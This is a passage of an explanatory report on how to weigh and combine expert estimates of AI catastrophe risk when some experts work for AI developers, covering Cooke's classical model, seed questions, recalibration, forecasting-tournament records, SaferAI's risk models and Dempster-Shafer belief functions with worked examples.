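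If the limit were 5%, the choice would be much easier. With equal weights, correcting the employees' estimate would put the combined estimate over the limit if they had understated the odds by a factor of just 1.16. With the lower weight, the combined estimate is already over the limit, and would stay there unless the employees had overstated the odds almost ninefold.

The assessor should also consider whether C and D are biased. If she believes that campaigning or self-selection leads these outsiders to overstate the odds twofold, and is as unsure of this as she is of the employees' bias, both groups get equal weight again and the result falls from 10.6% to 5.7%. Correcting only the employees assumes that the outsiders have no bias, which is as much a guess as the threefold figure. She should also include her prior. If she had started with a loose expectation of around 1% (a variance of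 4 in log-odds) instead of a flat prior, the 10.6% would become 8.8%.

In their AI risk models, Murray and colleagues use sensitivity analysis to find which uncertain quantity contributes most to the upper end of the risk, and suggest looking for the disagreement between experts that affects the result most. The same approach can help an assessor decide what to investigate next. Suppose A and B know more than the outsiders, so that their noise has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. While the assessor remains unsure of their bias, their better knowledge lowers the estimate only from 10.6% to 9.9%. If she established that they understate the odds exactly threefold, they would deserve 80% of the weight and the estimate would fall to 5.3%. In this example, finding out how biased the employees are would change the estimate far more than asking more employees.

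Some decisions can be made without knowing the size of the bias. Kantor notes that someone dividing money between defences needs estimates that are either accurate or all inflated by the same factor, because a common factor doesn't affect the comparison. An employee who understates every risk threefold can still say which of two models is more dangerous, or which of three safeguards to improve first. Her comparisons are no longer reliable if her stake differs between the options, for instance because her own team built one of the safeguards.

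## Can test questions and past forecasts set the weights?

The threefold bias in the panel calculation was a guess. An assessor could replace part of it with data by asking the experts other questions, waiting until the correct answers are known, and giving more weight to those who did well. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Scientists used it to advise on the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and public health agencies have used it to estimate risks they had little data on.

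### How the classical model works

The Classical Model relies on seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or soon will. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend seed questions on the same subject as the real one, whose answers will be known shortly after the experts reply. In their example, experts meet in November 2019 to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. Good seed questions would be about the figures for 2015 to 2018 that the World Health Organization is about to publish.

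The procedure has five steps:

1. Each expert answers every seed question with three numbers: a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a high value with a 95% chance of being too high.
2. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert would find 5% of the true values in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.
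3. The analyst counts the true values in each bin and calculates how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This p-value is the expert's calibration score.
4. The analyst also scores how informative the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight at all.

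For step 3, let n be the number of seeds, s the share of true values that fell in a bin, and p the share expected there. The analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bins, counting an empty bin as zero, and multiplies the total by 2n. For a well-calibrated expert, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value. With ten seeds, two experts might do as follows:

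| | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Second expert | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7.38 | 0.06 |

The true value fell below the second expert's low value on three of the ten questions, when she should have expected that on one question in twenty. The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value in a bin, and true values can only be counted in whole numbers.

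The information score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one that covers everyone's answers. Suppose the answers range from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 20, 40 and 70 as her three numbers scores 0.39, while one who gives 35, 40 and 50 scores 1.45. Calibration scores usually differ by much more than this, so they largely determine the weights. If the two experts in the table had equally informative ranges, the first would get about eleven times the weight of the second.

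That is a harsh penalty when only two of their ten answers fell in different bins. With so few seed questions, two perfectly calibrated experts will often get weights that differ by a factor of two or more by chance.

The score also ignores the direction of an expert's errors. Bin counts of 0, 3, 4 and 3 would get the same score of 0.06 as 3, 4, 3 and 0, although the first expert's estimates were too low and the second's too high. If the seeds were counts of harmful incidents, the first pattern would suggest that the expert plays down harm. The classical model would give her less weight but would not raise her estimates.

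### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights gave a better combined score in 32 of the 33. But this comparison was too easy for performance weights, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to score the results.

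A fairer test would use the real questions, but their answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the seeds, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over all such splits. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

The performance-weighted combinations won because they were more precise. On unseen questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. A decision-maker who needs a narrow range might accept that trade-off, but it might not suit someone assessing a catastrophe, since a range that is too narrow can leave out the worst outcomes.

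Independent researchers have found less support for the model. Robert Clemen tested it by removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights with the others and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be chance. His method is somewhat biased against them, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight in predicting that question. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) split the seed questions in an older set of studies in every possible way, which produced 75 million predictions. The median of the performance-weighted combination was closer to the truth in 74% of them, although these predictions reuse the same few hundred answers many times.

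Cooke has a stake in the answer, since he invented the model and co-wrote the 2017 study. The study compares the two methods on the product of calibration and information, which is also the score his model is built to maximise. But he and his colleagues made their data public, which allowed Clemen and others to check the claims.

Hanea and Nane, who are sympathetic to the model, concede that equal weights often do well when the aim is a single best estimate, but they think performance weights are better for describing uncertainty. The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any particular formula, because Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

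### Good scores on neutral questions

One of the classical model's main assumptions, according to Hanea and Nane, is that an expert who does well on the seed questions will do well on the real question. They give reasons for caution even when no expert has a stake in the outcome. Researchers don't yet know how well experts carry their skill over to neighbouring subjects. A couple of studies found that experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

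The assumption is much weaker when an expert has a stake in the outcome. Suppose the assessor tests the panel with ten questions about last year's cybercrime losses. Employee A scores 0.68, like the first expert, while B, C and D each score 0.06, and all four give equally informative ranges. A then gets 79% of the weight, and the linear pool falls from 8.25% to 3.0%. If the cut-off excluded the other three, the panel's estimate would be A's 1%.

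A has earned her score, but it shows only that she understands cybercrime and knows the limits of her knowledge. Her employer doesn't care what she says about last year's losses, so those answers can't show how she would answer a question it does care about. This is true whether an employee slants her answer on purpose or her beliefs have shifted without her noticing. A good score could even lend authority to a biased estimate.

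The question format is another difficulty, because the classical model scores ranges for quantities, whereas the panel gave the probability of a single event. Hanea and Nane advise asking seed questions in exactly the same form as the real question, so the assessor would do better to use yes-or-no seed questions or to ask the panel for a quantity, such as the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks.

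### Seeds that carry the same stake

An assessor could instead choose seeds on which the company would like a particular answer. For A and B, these might include:

- whether outside testers will get past the next model's safeguards within a week
- what the model will score on an independent test of its hacking ability
- how many serious incidents involving the model the company will report in the six months after release
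- whether the company will have to add new safeguards after release.

Low answers to these questions would suit the company, as a low estimate of catastrophe would, and the answers will be known within a year. The assessor should collect the estimates before anyone runs the tests, and outsiders should measure the results. Otherwise an employee may already know the result or be able to influence it, for example by deciding what counts as a serious incident.

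The assessor could also ask everyone the same questions about a rival's model. If A is accurate about the rival but too optimistic about her own company, the error is probably not due to lack of skill. But the gap between her two sets of answers may overstate her bias about her own model, because her interests may also lead her to exaggerate the rival's dangers. The outsiders' answers to both sets of questions would help separate the two effects.

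A simple calculation shows how many test questions this would take. Suppose each event on a list of yes-or-no questions has a true chance of 30%, but an employee who understates the odds threefold says 12.5%. The assessor will suspect her if so many of the events happen that the chance of seeing at least that many would be below 5% were her figure right.

| Number of questions | Events she expects | Events that happen on average | Events needed for suspicion | Chance of detecting her bias |
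|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 58% |
| 40 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 80% |

So twenty questions would detect a threefold bias only slightly more often than not. In practice the test would be even weaker, because questions about the same model aren't independent. If the model turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking, even an honest employee may get several answers wrong at once. The assessor would do better to spread her questions over several models and years.

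The seed questions must also be about fairly common events. If each event had a 2% chance of happening, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of twenty such events happened. But the panel is estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe, so the assessor has to assume that people distort rare risks about as much as common ones.

Incident counts also have problems. At a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues, participants noted that damage estimates vary widely between sources. Software vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. An employee who predicted few incidents could appear to be right because her company reported few.

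An expert who wants to mislead the assessor can also answer the seed questions honestly and distort only the answer that matters. Seed questions that touch on the expert's stake discourage this, because an honest answer about the next model's hacking ability may embarrass the company, but they don't prevent it. They work better on an employee whose stake has shifted her actual beliefs, since she doesn't know she has anything to hide.

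### Correcting an expert from her record

The assessor can also use these results to recalibrate an expert, which means correcting her estimates instead of her weight. Suppose she gave a 10% chance to each of forty events, and eight of them happened. The odds should have been 0.25 instead of 0.11, so she understated them by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 in log-odds. If the same shift applied to her estimate of catastrophe, 1% would become 2.2%. With a longer record, the assessor could fit a line relating her log-odds to the log-odds of what happened. The line would also show whether her estimates are too extreme, as overconfident people's estimates tend to be.

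On the hypothetical panel, twenty stake-carrying seeds would measure the employees' shared bias with a standard error of about 0.49 in log-odds, assuming that the questions are independent and each event has a 30% chance. The assessor started with a guess of threefold understatement and a variance of 1. She can combine this guess with the test results and run the earlier model again:

| Evidence about the employees' bias | Employees' share of the weight | Panel's probability |
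|---|---|---|
| None, only the assessor's guess | 25% | 10.6% |
| Seeds show threefold understatement | 42% | 8.6% |
| Seeds show no bias | 42% | 6.1% |

The employees' estimates gain weight in both cases, even when the seed questions confirm that they understate the odds threefold, because the assessor now knows better how much to raise them. An honest company therefore has a reason to let its staff take such a test. The figures depend on the bias being the same for the seed questions as for the catastrophe. If the employees' stake is much larger for the catastrophe, the test will underestimate their bias.

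An expert's errors also depend on how much she knows. Ville Satopää and colleagues used forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies to develop a model that divides forecasting performance into bias, information and noise. Bias is an average tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much the forecasts rise when an event is going to happen. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as giving different answers to similar questions on different days. They used the model to study training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters, and found that less noise consistently contributed to the improvement in all three.

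The division matters for experts with a stake in the outcome because an insider can be both biased and well informed. Suppose six of twenty questions turn out "yes". An employee said 30% for those six and 5% for the other fourteen, so her average forecast was 12.5%, although 30% of the questions turned out "yes". An outsider with no bias and no information said 30% every time. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

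| Forecaster | Probability for the six events | Probability for the fourteen non-events | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, unbiased but uninformed | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Employee, biased but informed | 30% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Employee after multiplying her odds by four | 63% | 17% | 0.06 |

The employee is more accurate than the outsider even before correction, and far more accurate after it. An assessor who excluded her for bias would lose the best forecaster available. The correction looks better here than it would in practice, because the same twenty answers were used both to estimate the factor of four and to test it, but the reason for correcting an informed insider's estimates instead of ignoring them still holds.

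### What AI forecasters' records show

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a long-run test of people who make forecasts about AI. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI and other dangers, some with answers due within a few years and others in 2100. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

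Results on the short-run questions have not so far shown which group to trust on the long-run ones. When the institute scored the first questions to come due, in 2025, it found no clear relationship between a person's accuracy and their estimate of the long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

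The experts were closer on that question, but one should be careful about giving them more weight for it. When AI advances faster than expected, people who predicted slow progress are proved wrong at once, while those who predicted too much can't be proved wrong until their deadlines pass. Early scores therefore tend to favour people who expect rapid progress. Predicting a mathematics result also takes different knowledge from judging whether governments could contain a dangerous system, which matters more for estimating the risk of extinction.

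The organisers couldn't wait for outcomes on the questions about 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The superforecasters who did this best gave a much lower median probability of extinction from AI, 0.088%. This isn't a reason to give the lower figure more weight, because a person can be good at predicting other people's opinions even when those opinions are wrong.

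The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel includes technical staff from leading AI companies, so it might supply the missing data. None of the main risk questions in its survey of May and June 2026 had come due by early October. One of them, on cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, should have a partial answer in 2027. The institute reports that the median expert expected these losses to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and to $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts will be awkward to score because nobody will know until 2030 which condition was met.

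The question about the first government restriction on an AI release had a different problem. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the question covered only initial public releases, and the models were already public. Someone who predicted such a restriction for 2026 has so far received no credit, even though a similar event occurred. With only a few questions resolved each year, such details of wording could decide an expert's weight.

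No one appears to have published separate forecasting scores for AI developers' staff. The institute could produce them as its questions resolve, since it knows which panellists work for the companies. Scores for those panellists on questions about their own employers' models would be especially useful.

### What current AI risk models do

The nonprofit SaferAI produces the most detailed AI risk models that rely on expert panels, and it doesn't weight the experts by performance. In its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of creating working malware with help from AI models of different abilities. Without AI, the figure was 25%. The experts' averages were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the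 hardest hacking exercises.

SaferAI took plain averages but left out two experts who had misread the question, as conversations after the workshop confirmed. This was a large adjustment, because only seven people had answered every question. Leaving out an expert gives them a weight of zero, and the analysts did this after seeing the experts' answers. They had a good reason and published everyone's anonymised estimates, but it would have been safer to agree on a rule beforehand or test whether each expert had understood the question.

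For the later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. They weighted all nine equally but also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average admitted to more uncertainty. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of her range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They treat this as a measure of how reasonably people respond to disagreement, and point out that the whole group could be wrong. The measure would be a poor basis for weights, because an employee who had seen a confidential test result might be right even though she was quite certain and far from the average.

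SaferAI also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts, and gave their answers equal weight too. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. There is no evidence that the lower estimates reflect Anthropic's interests, but SaferAI could test this cheaply by putting the same questions to models from several developers and checking whether each model gives lower estimates of the harm its own maker's products could do.

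One of SaferAI's checks resembles a seed question. Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities for a baseline risk model, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This suggests that he knew his field and was paying attention, although three is a small number and he had no reason to want the false figures to stand. An assessor could give an employee of an AI developer a similar document in which some errors make her company's model look safer and others make it look more dangerous. If she caught mainly the errors that make the model look more dangerous, the assessor would have evidence of bias before any forecast came due.

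Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises to train them, not to set weights. They also hope to register predictions before uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, and to use the results to test the risk model as a whole. If they also recorded each expert's own prediction, including those of employees of the developer whose model is being tested, every study would supply a few test questions where some experts have a stake in the answer.

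## How do belief functions handle a source that may be unreliable?

An assessor who gives an expert less weight still ends up with a single probability, which doesn't show whether it rests on good evidence or very little. Dempster-Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, lets her assign part of the support to "don't know". Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, traces it to a 1967 paper by the statistician Arthur Dempster and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer, and lists uses in medicine, defence, finance and climate research. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, found that probabilistic methods still predominate and that many fields make little practical use of evidence-based methods like this one. They think evidence-based methods suit problems where knowledge is lacking.

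### A witness who is reliable 80% of the time

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) introduces belief functions with the example of Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable and says that Colonel Mustard committed a murder. Her accusation justifies a belief of 0.8 that Mustard is guilty, but no belief that he is innocent. If she is unreliable, her accusation is not evidence either way, and Mustard may still be guilty. Ordinary probability cannot represent this, because an 80% chance of guilt implies a 20% chance of innocence.

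Evidence can also support a group of answers without favouring any one of them. Denœux's lecture slides, *Theory of belief functions*, describe a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary, and a witness who saw only that the murderer was a man. The witness is drunk 20% of the time, so 0.8 of the support goes to "Peter or John" and 0.2 to "any of the three". None goes to Mary alone, because the witness never accused her.

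A mass function divides one unit of support among sets of possible answers, as with the 0.8 and 0.2 here. Belief in a claim is the total mass of the sets that imply it. Plausibility is one minus the belief in the opposite claim, and the gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance. The belief that the murderer was a man is 0.8, and its plausibility is 1 because no evidence counts against it. For "Mary did it", belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.2.

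### Triplets for an AI catastrophe

If the only possible answers are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", an assessor can divide the mass into three numbers that add up to one, written as [for, against, don't know]. Belief in a catastrophe is the first number, and the plausibility of one is the first plus the third.

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed using these triplets for AI risk in May 2026. He compares the problem to rolling a die when you have seen only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so belief is 17% and plausibility is 67%. If asked for a probability, someone might say 33%, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Lohn calculates this as "for" divided by "for" plus "against". He argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from the unseen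 sides, not from the roll.

He then applies triplets to the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups, whose estimates of existential catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

| Group | Possible triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

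With these triplets, the groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against one. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. The groups' arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. The concerned group cited cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

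Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. He admits that experts have more practice with probabilities, and that their answers to the new questions could be less accurate.

### Discounting an expert

Shafer's discounting formula moves part of a source's support to "don't know". If a source has reliability r, the new triplet is:

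- for: r × for
- against: r × against
- don't know: 1 − r + r × don't know

Lohn applies this to an expert who puts the risk at 20% and claims no ignorance, which gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who thinks the expert is 30% reliable changes this to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Belief in a catastrophe falls from 0.2 to 0.06, but its plausibility rises from 0.2 to 0.76, because belief that there will be no catastrophe also falls, from 0.8 to 0.24.

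Discounting leaves the support for a catastrophe at a quarter of the support against it, so it is more like lowering an expert's weight than correcting a bias. It doesn't help if an employee's answers are always too low. Correcting that would take a discount that depends on the direction of the bias.

A source's reliability can be estimated from the record of similar sources. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer imagines that Betty tells him a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, so he has a 0.9 belief in the fallen tree, even though none of those witnesses ever mentioned a tree. Seed questions could supply a similar record for AI experts. The reliabilities used for the panel below are guesses, as was the threefold bias.

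### Combining two witnesses

Now suppose that a second witness, Miss Scarlett, is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer, the two witnesses can't both be reliable. Multiplying their reliabilities, on the assumption that they are independent, gives four cases:

| | Scarlett reliable (0.75) | Scarlett unreliable (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Peacock reliable (0.8)** | impossible: 0.60 | Mustard: 0.20 |
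| **Peacock unreliable (0.2)** | Plum: 0.15 | don't know: 0.05 |

Dempster's rule throws out the impossible case and divides the other three by their total, 0.4, so that they add up to one. This gives a belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 left for "don't know". Yager's rule instead moves the impossible case's 0.60 to "don't know", which raises it to 0.65 and leaves a belief of only 0.20 in Mustard's guilt.

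People seem to differ in a similar way. In *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, Curley (2007) asked people to judge evidence in invented legal cases. When the evidence pointed to different suspects, most people kept supporting the suspects it implicated, but a minority withdrew support and became undecided.

For two triplets, [f₁, a₁, d₁] and [f₂, a₂, d₂], the calculation is:

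- for: f₁f₂ + f₁d₂ + d₁f₂
- against: a₁a₂ + a₁d₂ + d₁a₂
- don't know: d₁d₂
- conflict: K = f₁a₂ + a₁f₂

Dempster's rule divides the first three by 1 − K, while Yager's rule adds K to "don't know".

### An employee at 2% and an outsider at 20%

If employee B and outsider D from the hypothetical panel both claim to have no ignorance, B's triplet is [0.02, 0.98, 0] and D's is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The products are 0.004 for a catastrophe, 0.784 against and 0.212 in conflict. Dempster's rule gives 0.004/0.788, or 0.5%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.4% and a plausibility of 21.6%.

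Dempster's rule gives such a low number because it treats the two estimates as independent evidence and measures both from a starting point of 50%. D's 20% is below 50%, so it counts as further evidence against a catastrophe. If B and D had both started from 1% instead, combining their evidence would give 34%.

Discounting changes the result a good deal. Suppose the assessor gives B a reliability of 0.3, because of her stake, and gives D 0.8. Their triplets become [0.006, 0.294, 0.7] and [0.16, 0.64, 0.2], and their products are:

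| | D: for (0.16) | D: against (0.64) | D: don't know (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: for (0.006)** | for: 0.001 | conflict: 0.004 | for: 0.001 |
| **B: against (0.294)** | conflict: 0.047 | against: 0.188 | against: 0.059 |
| **B: don't know (0.7)** | for: 0.112 | against: 0.448 | don't know: 0.140 |

The total is 0.114 for a catastrophe, 0.695 against, 0.140 for "don't know" and 0.051 in conflict. Dividing the first three by 0.949, the share not in conflict, gives [0.120, 0.732, 0.148], so the belief in a catastrophe is 0.12 and its plausibility is 0.27. Most of the belief comes from the case where D is reliable and B tells the assessor nothing.

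The result depends heavily on B's reliability, even if D's stays at 0.8:

| B's reliability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

If outsider C, who said 10%, also has a reliability of 0.8, adding C lowers the belief from 0.12 to 0.05 and the plausibility from 0.27 to 0.09, even though C's estimate is five times B's. Adding employee A, with a reliability of 0.3, brings the belief to 0.04 and the plausibility to 0.06 for the whole panel.

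### What does an expert mean by 20%?

These calculations assume that D's 20% means 0.8 of evidence against a catastrophe. But D might mean 0.2 of evidence for a catastrophe with the rest unknown, which would be [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks people often talk this way. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), he observes that someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" still expects the listener to become more confident that it's true.

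If D meant this, the same reliabilities would give a belief of 0.12 and a plausibility of 0.74. Belief hardly changes, but plausibility almost triples. Lohn finds a similar effect with two experts at 15% and 20%. If the rest of each expert's probability is treated as ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and their plausibility is 1. If it is treated as evidence against, Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. An assessor who can still ask the expert for the missing number therefore shouldn't guess it when converting a probability into a triplet.

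### When experts disagree almost completely

Lohn concedes that the theory can produce paradoxes, citing Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). Lotfi Zadeh's well-known example involves experts who almost totally disagree. In a made-up case of the same type, two investigators are looking into a data leak. One gives 0.95 to an outside hacker and 0.05 to a software fault, and the other gives 0.95 to a dishonest employee and 0.05 to a software fault. The fault is the only cause that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule assigns it a belief of 100%, although both thought it very unlikely.

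Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the problem is in the inputs. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) notes that such problems often come from describing the situation incorrectly or incompletely. Here, each investigator completely ruled out the other's explanation, which amounts to claiming infallibility. If the assessor discounts each investigator's report to reflect a reliability of 90%, Dempster's rule puts 0.45 on the hacker, 0.45 on the employee and only 0.06 on the software fault. Yager's rule avoids the paradox without discounting, by assigning 0.9975 to "don't know".

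The reply is convincing for this case, but the assessor has to remember to discount before applying the rule. The problem is also easier to miss when there are only two outcomes. If one expert says 1% and the other says 99%, Dempster's rule gives exactly 50% with no ignorance, the same triplet as for a fair coin. An assessor should therefore always report the conflict K, which is 0.98 here, with the result.

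### Experts who have read the same papers

Dempster's rule assumes its sources are independent. As Denœux points out, Dempster warned that "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences" are not. Members of an AI panel have usually read many of the same papers, and colleagues at one company may also have seen the same internal tests.

Discounting doesn't solve this. Suppose ten employees all give B's answer of 2%, and the assessor gives each a reliability of only 0.3. Combining their answers with D's discounted triplet reduces the belief in a catastrophe to 0.007 and its plausibility to 0.014. The rule treats each employee's reliability as independent of the others', so it gives very little weight to the possibility that all ten are unreliable. But all ten may be unreliable if they share a bias.

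Denœux's cautious rule is meant for sources that are reliable but overlap. For a triplet, it works in three steps:

1. The assessor measures each expert's evidence for a catastrophe by d/(f + d), and the evidence against by d/(a + d). A lower number means stronger evidence.
2. For each side separately, she keeps only the strongest evidence that any expert offers.
3. She combines the two pieces she has kept with Dempster's rule.

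B's discounted triplet has scores of 0.99 for a catastrophe and 0.70 against, while D's has scores of 0.56 and 0.24. A lower score means stronger evidence, so D's evidence is stronger on both sides and the combined result is D's triplet, [0.16, 0.64, 0.2]. Adding ten or a hundred employees like B doesn't change this result. For the whole panel, the rule uses D's evidence for a catastrophe and C's evidence against it, which gives a belief of 0.15 and a plausibility of 0.33.

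The cautious rule stops a company from gaining influence just by having more employees on the panel, but it can also discard useful information. If B had seen a confidential test that D didn't know about, her evidence would be separate from D's and should count. Dempster's rule suits experts who share no evidence, and the cautious rule suits experts whose evidence overlaps heavily. Most panels are somewhere in between.

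### Different rules, different answers

For B and D, with reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, four rules give these results:

| Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Yager's | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Cautious | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Logarithmic pooling of the triplets | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Lohn suggests the last rule for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. He calls the variety of results an important shortcoming of the approach and says no rule is always preferable. Denœux adds that most rules designed to handle conflict are not associative, so with three or more sources the result can depend on which ones the assessor combines first.

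An assessor who tries several rules and then picks one can influence the result, as she could by choosing a bias correction after seeing the estimates. She would have less room to do this if she decided beforehand how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Ordinary pooling formulas also give different results from the same estimates.

### Pearl's criticism

Pearl's more basic objection is that belief in a claim is the probability that the evidence proves it, while decision-makers usually need the probability that the claim is true. An engineer deciding whether to replace a part wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, but belief gives the probability that nothing else could explain the breakdown.

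He illustrates the difference with a bet. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a coin. Paul gets $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his belief that he will win is zero, because neither result of the toss would guarantee it. If Mary tells him which sandwich she made, his belief rises to 0.5, whether it's ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief might therefore pay to find out which it is, even though neither answer would change the chance of winning.

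Shafer replies that the principle behind this example depends on conditioning, which means revising a belief after learning something. He says conditioning is clearly justified only when people know in advance what they could learn. People seldom know this with everyday evidence. But the reply is less helpful to a regulator who has ordered a safety test with two possible results, because she does know what she could learn.

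Pearl also shows that the gap between belief and plausibility can disappear without any gain in knowledge. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with a probability of 1/3. A jailer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would have chosen. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, even though how the jailer would have chosen is still unknown.

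Shafer points out that ordinary probability goes wrong in the same way if the prisoner ignores how the jailer decides what to tell him. He warns that people who revise their beliefs on whatever information arrives may be manipulated by those who supply it. If a developer chooses which test results to publish, an assessor who takes them at face value makes the same mistake as the prisoner, whichever theory she uses.

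Some writers treat belief and plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a true probability. Shafer rejects this because his 0.9 for the fallen tree is based on how reliable witnesses have been, not on how often trees fall. Smets (2000) blames most of the confusion in the field on several different models sharing the name Dempster-Shafer. A report that gives a policymaker "0.12 to 0.27" should therefore explain that the numbers measure support, or readers will take them for a confidence interval.

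### From an interval to a decision

A regulator who must approve or refuse a model can't act on an interval alone. One standard solution is the pignistic probability, which Denœux describes as the step from beliefs to decisions. It divides the mass of each set equally among the answers in it. For B and D under Dempster's rule, half of the 0.148 for "don't know" goes to catastrophe, which gives 0.120 + 0.074, or 19%. Martin (2010) notes in *Theory of belief functions* that the result always lies between belief and plausibility.

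The equal split brings back an assumption that the theory was supposed to avoid. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes an expert who gives one component a 30% chance of having caused a failure and knows nothing about the other two. Splitting the remainder equally would give each of those components 35%, a precise figure based on no knowledge. The split also depends on how the question is worded. Complete ignorance gives a 50% chance of catastrophe if the outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, but 67% if the assessor lists cyber and biological catastrophes separately.

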